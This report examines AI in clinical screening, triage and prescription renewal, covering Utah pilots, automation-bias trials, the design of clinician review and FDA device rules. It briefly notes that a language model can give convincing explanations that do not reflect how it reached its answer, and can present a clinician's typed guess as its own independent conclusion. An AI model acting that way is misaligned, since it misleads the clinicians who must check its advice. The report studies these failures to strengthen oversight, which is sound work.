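
Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 finds 15 more cases and requires 133 extra tests for each one. Lowering it again to 30 finds another five, with 397 extra tests for each. More people will also be wrongly diagnosed with tuberculosis, because the laboratory test is imperfect too. If it gives a false positive for 1% of people without the disease, about 30 people would be misdiagnosed at a threshold of 50 and about 50 at a threshold of 30.

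A less sensitive threshold can find more cases when laboratory tests are limited. Suppose the programme can afford only 3,060 laboratory tests but has plenty of X-ray capacity. At a threshold of 50, it can screen 10,000 people and find 90 cases. At 70, it can screen about 28,700 people and find about 215. But at 70 the programme would also clear about 72 people who have tuberculosis, so staff would need to tell everyone with a clear X-ray to come back if a cough persists.

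The choice of threshold also depends on prevalence. If 15% of the people were ill, as in Dhaka, the programme would need fewer than three tests per case found at a threshold of 50, so it might be able to use a lower threshold. The local sample also has to include enough cases. If the software detects 45 of 50 cases, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Where 1% of people are ill, a programme would have to test about 5,000 people to find 50 cases. It should repeat the exercise when the supplier changes the software.

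### What these tasks have in common

Each of these tools answers one question, which a clinician or a screening programme has already decided is the right one for the patient. For example, a person with diabetes is due for an eye check, or a GP is worried about a mole. "Autonomous" describes only the step of answering that question.

The input is also controlled, because trained staff take the picture and either they or the software can usually recognise a bad one. Developers can measure how often the tool is wrong by checking its results against a reading centre's grade, a sputum test or a biopsy, for example. Every positive result leads to a particular specialist or test.

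Open-ended symptom chat has none of these features. A person who types "I feel dizzy" may have any of a hundred problems, and a chatbot that recognises a stroke may still fail on worsening asthma, as ChatGPT Health did. A trial with a couple of hundred diseased eyes can give a reasonable estimate of sensitivity for one disease. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 unrelated cases for each kind of emergency, so a developer who has to test a chatbot on 50 kinds would need about 15,000.

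Missing information is also harder for a chatbot to detect than a blurred photograph is for imaging software, because a message that omits the sudden onset of a headache can look complete. A chatbot's accuracy is harder to measure too, because doctors often disagree about urgency and a patient who stays at home may leave no record of the outcome. The conversation usually ends with advice rather than an appointment, and most users whom Symptomate told to go to an emergency room did not intend to go.

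Triage tools can still underrate urgency when they have better input. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, gave two language-model triage tools 10,030 cases from emergency department records and compared their answers with the hospital's own five-level urgency rating. The tool that used only a prompt under-triaged 13.1% of cases, and the one that added written rules under-triaged 29.8%. Among patients in the most urgent group, who need immediate life-saving treatment, the tools under-triaged 67.1% and 85.1%, respectively.

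Those last figures are less worrying than they look for someone deciding at home whether to go to hospital, because the prompt-only tool nearly always put these patients in the second most urgent group, who also need emergency care. But the tool with rules put 45.1% of them in the third group or lower. It was also more consistent, giving the same urgency level every time when the researchers repeated 40 cases 20 times each. Written rules can protect patients from a known failure, such as a missed asthma attack, but these results show that they can also make a tool repeat the same mistake consistently.

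One way to make chat safer is to let the software handle only the cases it is confident about. Sivanathan and colleagues describe such a telemedicine study by Saenz and others, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters that passed a confidence filter and 87.0% of those that did not. Sivanathan and colleagues object that the filter makes the software look better than it is. That is true if a company advertises the 96.3% as its accuracy for everyone. But if the remaining patients all see a clinician, the filter is a sensible form of oversight, much like sending doubtful X-rays to a radiologist.

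A more serious limit is that the study included only encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, so it left out the confusing cases in which a missed emergency is most likely. A filter that works in one product also may not work in another, since ChatGPT Health's confidence scores were nearly useless for spotting its mistakes.

### When the alternative is no care

The best argument for autonomous tools is that many people will otherwise get no examination. Wolf, Channa and colleagues tested this in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), randomly assigning 164 young people with diabetes to either an eye check by software at their usual diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. All 81 people in the software group had the check, while only 18 of the 83 in the referral group (22%) saw a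 specialist within six months.

A tool that makes more mistakes than a specialist can still find more disease if it reaches more people. The comparison depends on three shares multiplied together:

share of ill people found and treated = share examined × sensitivity × share who get follow-up care

In the software group, 25 people had an abnormal result and 16 of them (64%) saw a specialist. If the software had the 87% sensitivity of IDx-DR, about 56% of those with disease would reach a specialist (100% × 87% × 64%). If only 22% of patients turned up to see a specialist directly, even one who never missed anything would find only 22% of cases. The comparison is rough because it combines two trials with different patients, but the difference is large. Missed follow-up also removes much of the software's benefit, since it would detect 87% of those with disease but only 56% would reach a specialist.

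The same calculation can count against a tool. If someone would have seen a doctor but uses a chatbot instead, access hasn't improved, and any false reassurance is a new harm. Some chatbot users could have seen a doctor and others couldn't, though in KFF's March poll far more users gave speed as a major reason than gave the lack of a provider or appointment. Nobody has measured how the gains for people without a doctor compare with the losses for people who skip one, and the balance probably differs between countries and between rich and poor users.

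Supporters expect access to care to get worse. Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer of the hospital group Intermountain Health, said that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). He described AI as a bridge to a new model of care. A shortage is a good reason to test autonomous tools, but it isn't evidence that a particular tool is safe.

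Sivanathan and colleagues argue that autonomous triage has not yet been shown to be safe for patients who arrive with an unexplained complaint. In a review they cite, only 19 of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine were prospective randomised trials with real-world data. They also describe a system that reportedly outperformed physicians on emergency department cases, but the patients' histories came from discharge summaries that clinicians had already written. Before anyone allows autonomous triage, they want tests that deliberately withhold information, count a missed emergency as much worse than a false alarm, and use simulated patients only once results with them have been shown to predict results with real patients.

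The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the evidence for access comes almost entirely from narrow tasks and the criticism is about open-ended ones. Anyone who uses the eye-screening results to defend a general chatbot needs separate evidence that the chatbot is accurate and that its users go on to get care.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing software that goes beyond screening. The state can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to try an AI product, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement that lets software from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the scheme as a response to provider shortages and costs, and reports that it covers 192 drugs.

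The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how software can renew a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current medicine. The software checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent blood tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the dose or start a new drug. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

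This is much closer to eye screening than to open-ended chat, because the software answers a narrow question and can refer doubtful cases. But the question changes with the drug, and the drugs range from vitamin E to blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The input is only partly controlled, because the label and the database confirm the prescription but much of the information about side effects comes from the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the software should also need access to the patient's health record.

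Oversight decreases in three phases. Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives anything, then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients only after the pharmacy has received it. In the third phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The plan lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but it gives no minimum score for moving to the next phase.

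The first phase covers only 250 patients for 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The monthly audits are even less likely to find rare errors. If the software made one dangerous renewal in every 1,000 and handled 1,000 a month, the audit's 10% sample would have about a one in ten chance of including a dangerous renewal.

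Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. The 91% is the fairer figure because the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

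Physicians considered 31% of the software's refusals too cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This is the same choice as moving the threshold in tuberculosis screening. Fewer patients would be wrongly refused, but the software would probably also approve more renewals that a physician would have stopped. The company should report the number of each type of error.

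These results are weak evidence about autonomous use, because physicians were still approving every renewal in August. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit to manipulate the software. Doctronic's application also cites a study in which the software's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Those visits were not renewals, and the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of them.

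The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use, and it argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctronic claims in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the software may ask more questions than many patients get now, even if it falls short of the assessment the board wants. A fair trial would compare the software with current practice in doctors' offices, and count missed side effects as well as missed doses.

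The access argument is also weaker here than for eye screening. Everyone who uses the service has already had a prescription from a clinician, and Doctronic offers a video visit with a doctor for $39. Becker's Hospital Review reports that an automated renewal costs $4. The saving matters to someone on a low income who takes several drugs, but without automated renewal, many users would pay more for an appointment rather than go untreated.

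Utah has kept the pilot, with two drugs removed from the list, and approved other pilots. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, software from Legion Health can renew some prescriptions but must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. These rules are sensible, but they work only if the patient mentions the problem or the software asks about it.

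Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its software issues first prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot began in October with eight topical acne treatments. The software scores the acne from a scan of the face, considers the patient's medical history and chooses a treatment. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly after they are issued, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said such software should have to meet the same high standards as doctors, and doubted that it could.

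Nolla's software has less evidence behind it than IDx-DR had, but its mistakes should do less harm, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A more serious risk is that it treats something that isn't acne. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

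## Making clinician review catch the tool's errors

Doctronic and Nolla both had to start with physicians checking the software's prescriptions. These checks only help when the physicians notice the software's mistakes, and in experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong advice, they often accepted it.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose 100 people who need urgent care use a tool, and it misses 10 of them. The table uses invented catch rates to show how many people are still missed after review.

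| What the reviewer sees | Share of the tool's misses caught | People still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the tool's answer | 80% | 2 |
| Every case, after the tool has called it "normal" | 30% | 7 |
| Only the cases the tool flagged | 0% | 10 |

The calculation behind it is:

people still missed = sick people × (1 − tool's sensitivity) × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the reviewer's sensitivity among the tool's misses, which may be much lower than their sensitivity among all patients. A doctor who normally recognises 90% of emergencies may recognise a much smaller share of these 10, because cases the tool misses are often hard for doctors too.

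A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can add to the missed emergencies. If the reviewer wrongly clears 5 of the 90 people the tool correctly flagged, 15 people go without urgent care instead of 10.

### Why reviewers let mistakes through

Data from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) help separate two of the reasons. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that looks up guidelines and textbooks and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Results calculated from the paper's counts are less encouraging for the questions that CORA got wrong.

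| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

Even unaided, the physicians did much worse on the questions that CORA got wrong, which suggests that they and the software had some of the same weaknesses. Seeing CORA's wrong answer lowered their score on these questions from 52% to 34%. That drop looks like moderate automation bias on the usual, broad definition, though Chanda and colleagues reserve the term for almost complete deference and say their physicians were more discerning than that. The percentages are imprecise because they come from only 92 decisions and several physicians answered the same questions.

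CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. Because exam questions supply all the necessary facts, this result does not justify removing doctors from real consultations. It is consistent with the randomized trials by Goh and Everett that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, in which physicians working with a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone.

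The software can also repeat a clinician's mistake. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model may take up a diagnosis the clinician has typed and present it as an independent conclusion. If a doctor writes "probably migraine" and the model answers "migraine", the agreement is very weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

Missing information also makes the tool's errors hard for a reviewer to catch. If a patient never says that her headache began within seconds, a doctor who reads only the tool's summary has the same incomplete history as the tool. The doctor might notice that nobody asked about the onset, but this takes time. In one of Goh's trials, physicians with access to GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, whereas a service that brings in software to save doctors' time may expect them to decide faster.

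### Trials of wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which was correct for one group but contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

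Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with correct advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three with flawed advice, scores on those were about 28 points lower.

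The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. Other experiments compare physicians with their own unaided performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below their unaided level. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw the software's decision. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the software was wrong.

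Results can also look reassuring because the software was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists in a randomized crossover trial erred by adopting a wrong suggestion in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the software was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists made this mistake about one time in ten when its suggestion was wrong. They still did much better than the physicians in Chanda's study, though the tasks were different.

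### Experience and explanations

*Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
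| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may not be the same size in a clinic, because the researchers invented the "AI" suggestions and made 30% of them wrong after the initial run. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer.

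*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that inexperienced clinicians also have the most to gain from correct advice, so keeping the tool from them would mean losing that benefit. Asking clinicians how sure they are is unlikely to identify the decisions that need a second look. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with a correct suggestion and 40.0% with a wrong one, but their confidence did not vary with whether the suggestion was correct.

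Giving reviewers an explanation or a source to check does not reliably stop them from accepting the tool's errors. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized vignette study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Citations had mixed results in Chanda's study. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. This shows that a link to a source is not enough to make a reviewer check it properly. It doesn't prove that the citation changed the physicians' minds, because they may have rated a source as supportive after the answer had already persuaded them.

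A warning from other software may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The trial used six cases, and three of the ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on combined ratings from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

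The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. Other models can probably detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors a model makes by itself. Most of the models tested on the Mount Sinai asthma case rated it as less than an emergency, so a traffic light based on their ratings could have shown green.

### The Penda trials in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, software checks the clinician's work. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own. As the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult reviews them and shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for serious ones. The officer decides how to respond.

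*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) is the first large study of the tool. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the study, reports that across 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Independent physicians rated the errors, but this was a quality-improvement study, and these results don't show whether patients recovered better.

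Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days later. A panel of six independent family physicians then decided which patients had treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms that brought them back or an unplanned move to emergency care. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which group each patient was in.

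Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers, was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not show that the tool improved patients' health. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also provides little evidence about missed emergencies, because patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral could not take part.

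The panel judged that officers with the tool wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so better notes may partly reflect better text rather than better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used evidence beyond the notes. At two Nigerian clinics, on-site physicians examined and treated the same patients the health workers saw, and judged the workers' plans from before and after AI feedback without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check.

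Agweyu and colleagues also had the panel review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. The panel rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. Since officers fully followed only 195 alerts, at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses involved advice they did not fully follow. In this trial, underuse of good advice was a bigger problem than blind trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found both problems, and some clinicians lost trust sharply after seeing the software make a mistake.

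An alert can still help an individual patient. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her identify a baby's possible heart defect, "something I would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that software and clinicians can work safely together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them detect cancers. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test autonomous use.

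Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This measure doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of the original decision. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AI-supported screening therefore met the trial's test for being no worse.

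ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The rates amount to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support did not lead to many more missed cancers, and weak evidence that it prevented any.

The evidence of benefit comes from other measures. Sensitivity in the AI group was significantly higher than the 73.8% for standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) notes that earlier MASAI reports found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. Women in the AI group also had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers between screening rounds. This may eventually save lives, but two years is too short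 to tell.

Radiologists in MASAI could have deferred to the software as readily as those in Dratsch's experiment. But real screening software is wrong much less than 30% of the time, so deferring to it does harm less often.

### Physicians reviewing a chatbot's proposed plan

Google has tested a form of review for symptom conversations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted the company's AMIE chatbot to take a patient's history without giving a diagnosis or advice. The chatbot then wrote a structured note, a proposed plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician with at least five years' experience could edit all three and send the message, or ask to speak to the patient instead.

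The researchers compared the chatbot with two human groups, one of less experienced physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups worked under the same restriction as the chatbot and sent their plans to a reviewing physician. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Independent physicians rated the chatbot's history-taking and proposed plans more highly than those of either human group, and the decisions after review were better too. Reviewing a case took physicians less time than a full consultation had in earlier work.

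Nobody in the study was ill, so it can't show whether patients' health would improve. Clinicians don't normally take a history while avoiding all advice, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates how well clinicians perform. A reviewing physician took part in every comparison, so we can't tell from the chatbot's better results how many of its mistakes the review caught. One note reproduced in the paper left out that the patient might need hospital care, which is the kind of omission a reviewer has to notice.

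### Loss of skill

Review also depends on clinicians staying able to do the task themselves. A 2025 study at four Polish endoscopy centres raised concern that using AI could weaken this ability. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The researchers told The Hospitalist that the doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

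The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, so something else that changed between them may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because an unusually high rate in one period is likely to be lower in the next.

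Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
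| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance after AI differed significantly from its performance before. This study was not randomized either, and some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI could plausibly be anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was 31% lower, with a range of 11% to 47% lower. These ranges overlap, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even linked training with AI to better unaided work later, but they studied only six doctors.

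Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven, even in colonoscopy, and these studies did not directly measure how well clinicians judge urgency from a conversation. Having reviewers handle some cases without the tool is a reasonable precaution and would reveal any decline in skill.

### Designing the review

Having clinicians record their own judgment before they see the tool's answer makes that answer less likely to shape their first impression. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that a service can count both the right answers that became wrong and the mistakes that the tool corrected. But this does not eliminate automation bias, since Chanda's physicians recorded their judgment first and still gave up right answers. Showing the AI's opinion first can also help. In Everett's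 randomized trial, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The strongest reason to record the first judgment is that a service can then measure the tool's influence. Recording it takes time, so a busy service might require it only for serious complaints and a random share of the rest.

Showing reviewers the patient's own words can also help them catch what the chatbot's note is missing. In Vedadi's study, the reviewer's screen showed the full conversation beside the note, as the physicians who helped design the screen had requested. A reviewer can then see that the patient said "suddenly" but the note left it out, or that the chatbot never asked about it. This only helps if the reviewer has time to read the conversation. The reviewer also needs a quick way to contact the patient about anything the conversation didn't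 cover.

A service that reviews only flagged cases also needs to sample the cleared ones, as with automated labels, but a purely random sample is inefficient. Suppose a tool clears 10,000 people a month, 10 of them wrongly, and doctors check 500 at random. They have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 10. If 8 of the 10 are among 1,000 people with chest pain or breathlessness, a random 500 of those 1,000 would include 4 of the wrongly cleared people on average. Some of the sample should still come from all cleared cases at random, to find failures that nobody predicted. Mixing cleared cases into the ordinary queue without the tool's answer also prevents reviewers from assuming that those cases are safe.

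Caseload also needs a limit, although the evidence doesn't support a specific number. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. A doctor who approves 40 cases an hour has 90 seconds for each. At the other extreme, supervision in Google's clinic study of AMIE, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, took a doctor's attention for the whole conversation. A physician watched each one live and had instructions to interrupt if the patient seemed at risk of harm or became very distressed.

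A service can set its own limit by measuring how the catch rate changes as reviewers speed up. For this it needs to know how often reviewers correctly overrule the tool, and a simple agreement rate can't provide that. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, which could mean that the software was good or that the physicians weren't looking closely. Two separate rates are more informative:

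correct overruling = tool's wrong answers that the reviewer put right ÷ all the tool's wrong answers

harmful overruling = tool's right answers that the reviewer made wrong ÷ all the tool's right answers

In Chanda's study, the first rate was 34%, counting every decision where the physician's final answer was right although CORA's was wrong. The second rate was 10%. A service that tries to raise the first rate by telling reviewers to be more sceptical should check that the second does not rise too.

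Real errors may be too rare to measure quickly how often reviewers catch them. Estimating a catch rate of 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 errors. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 cases to see that many. A service can instead plant 60 old cases with known answers and wrong tool outputs in the review queue, and block those cases from reaching a patient. It should use mistakes the tool has made, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

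## Meeting the legal requirements before release

Before releasing a diagnostic tool in the United States, a developer has to work out whether the law treats it as a medical device. If it is a device, the developer may need evidence that it works and the FDA's permission, whereas a developer can release other software without either. Whether a tool counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, so two products that run the same model can face very different rules.

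### How intended use makes software a device

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out the legal definition of a device. It covers any instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in the cure, treatment or prevention of disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some kinds of software from this definition.

Under federal regulations, officials can infer a product's intended use from the company's statements, the product's design and the way the company sells it, even if the product carries a disclaimer. Similarly, under the FDA's policy on wellness products, a product loses its wellness status if its advertising, user interface or functions refer to specific diseases or recommend specific clinical action. An app that warns users about heart failure would therefore lose that status even if its developer called it a fitness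 tool.

A labeller that tags emergency notes so that a health department can count asthma attendances is probably not a device, because nobody uses its tags to diagnose or treat the patients. That changes if a hospital uses the same software to warn doctors about individual patients. The examples of devices in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) include software that searches a patient's information for signs of stroke or sepsis and alerts a professional. An agency that shares its labeller with a hospital should therefore check the legal status of the new use, even if nobody has changed the code.

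An X-ray reader that looks for collapsed lungs is clearly a device. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III), and many AI image readers are in Class II. Their makers usually have to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no equivalent product exists, a maker can use the De Novo route, as IDx-DR's did in 2018. Makers can sometimes show equivalence without a new study in patients, so FDA clearance is weak evidence that anyone has tested a tool prospectively, on patients as they arrive for care.

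The hardest case is a chatbot whose terms of use say it does not diagnose. Its legal status depends partly on an exclusion that Congress wrote for software used by professionals.

### The exclusion for decision support

Software that helps with clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four conditions in the table. The examples come from the FDA's guidance.

| Condition | Example that fails it |
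|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Software that highlights abnormalities on a scan |
| It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Software that diagnoses a sinus infection from the sound of a cough |
| It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | An insulin calculator for patients |
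| It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation | A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't disclose which information it used |

Because of the condition on images, software that reads X-rays is still a device even if a radiologist makes every final decision. Software that works from the radiologist's written report can be exempt. The FDA also counts an ordinary photograph as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, so the face scan that Nolla's software uses to score acne is a medical image. Utah can suspend its own rules for a company, but not federal ones.

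The line between information and a pattern is less obvious. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor are a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information their software needs, how it reaches a recommendation, what data it was developed on and how well it did in clinical studies, so that a professional can review the basis for its advice. The software should also show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's information. In one of the FDA's examples, a developer trained a mammogram follow-up tool on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but the tool still counts as a device. Doctors can't see which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which factors most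 influenced the advice.

A large language model could have trouble meeting this condition. It can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, and a doctor who checks only that explanation has not reviewed the basis for the advice. Citing a guideline is more useful because the doctor can read it, but the physicians in Chanda's study often accepted wrong answers when they thought a source supported them. The legal condition covers what the software is intended to make possible, and does not require a developer to show that doctors catch the software's errors.

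The FDA does take automation bias into account for urgent decisions. It reasons that a professional with little time is unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition. One of its examples is software that uses a radiologist's findings and other admission details to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. A tool that helps nurses identify emergencies would probably be a device for the same reason.

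### Why software for patients is different

The exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA states that software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A program that lists the likely causes of a headache and explains its reasoning may be exempt when a doctor uses it but a device when a patient does, because the patient usually lacks the training to judge its reasoning.

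For some low-risk products that meet the definition of a device, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning that it doesn't intend to require compliance with the rules. The examples in its separate policy on mobile medical apps have long included symptom checklists and questionnaires that suggest a suitable type of healthcare facility. This helps explain how symptom checkers can reach the public without FDA review.

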